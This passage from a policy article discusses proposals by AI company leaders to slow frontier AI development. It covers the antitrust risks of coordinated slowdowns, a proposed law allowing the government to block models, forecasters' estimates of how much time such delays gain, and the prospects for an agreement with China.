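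They had not agreed on how much to slow down. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. Critics suspected a political motive, since members of Congress were demanding action on AI and the midterm elections were weeks away. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

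AI companies that agree to wait for each other could also be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because a promise to slow down together may reduce what customers get for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed against the four companies on 18 September. The plaintiffs treat the public exchange of 12 September as a large part of the coordination they allege. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

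A slowdown by one company alone is therefore the safest legally, but also the most likely to make that company lose its place. Punishing a rival that broke a joint pledge would be legally riskier still, because competitors who act together against another company can face antitrust claims. Enforcement probably has to come from a government. Amodei anticipated some of this and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies or at least permit them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

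Some steps didn't need an exemption. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman calls embedded evaluators a "great idea", promises that OpenAI will have them too, and says the company doesn't need to wait for legislation to address safety. By December, METR was working inside Anthropic, six companies had signed the accord, and Anthropic had announced its six-week delay and 14-day wait. Anthropic had partly met Sacks's challenge, but none of these steps set a common pace for the industry.

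On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and let the government block a dangerous model's release or even its training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Blocking a model would delay its developer, and that kind of penalty can change who wins the race. Officials could also use the power to block models against companies they dislike, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this is a real danger. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

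### Whether a slowdown at home is enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports much of this but thinks it falls far short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need China's cooperation. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, but hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

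Lifland gives the group's median estimates of how much time each measure would gain. The figures for the two waiting periods assume that companies keep complying with them as AI takes over more of the research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

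In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, during which other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain, but the longest delay in the table would use up the American lead if China is three months behind.

Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. But China might use the pause to catch up while it negotiated. Much would depend on whether each side could tell what the other was doing.

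Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The speed limit would also be harder to check. Inspectors can test a finished model in a few weeks, but to enforce a speed limit they would have to know how each country was using its unreleased models, including secret ones.
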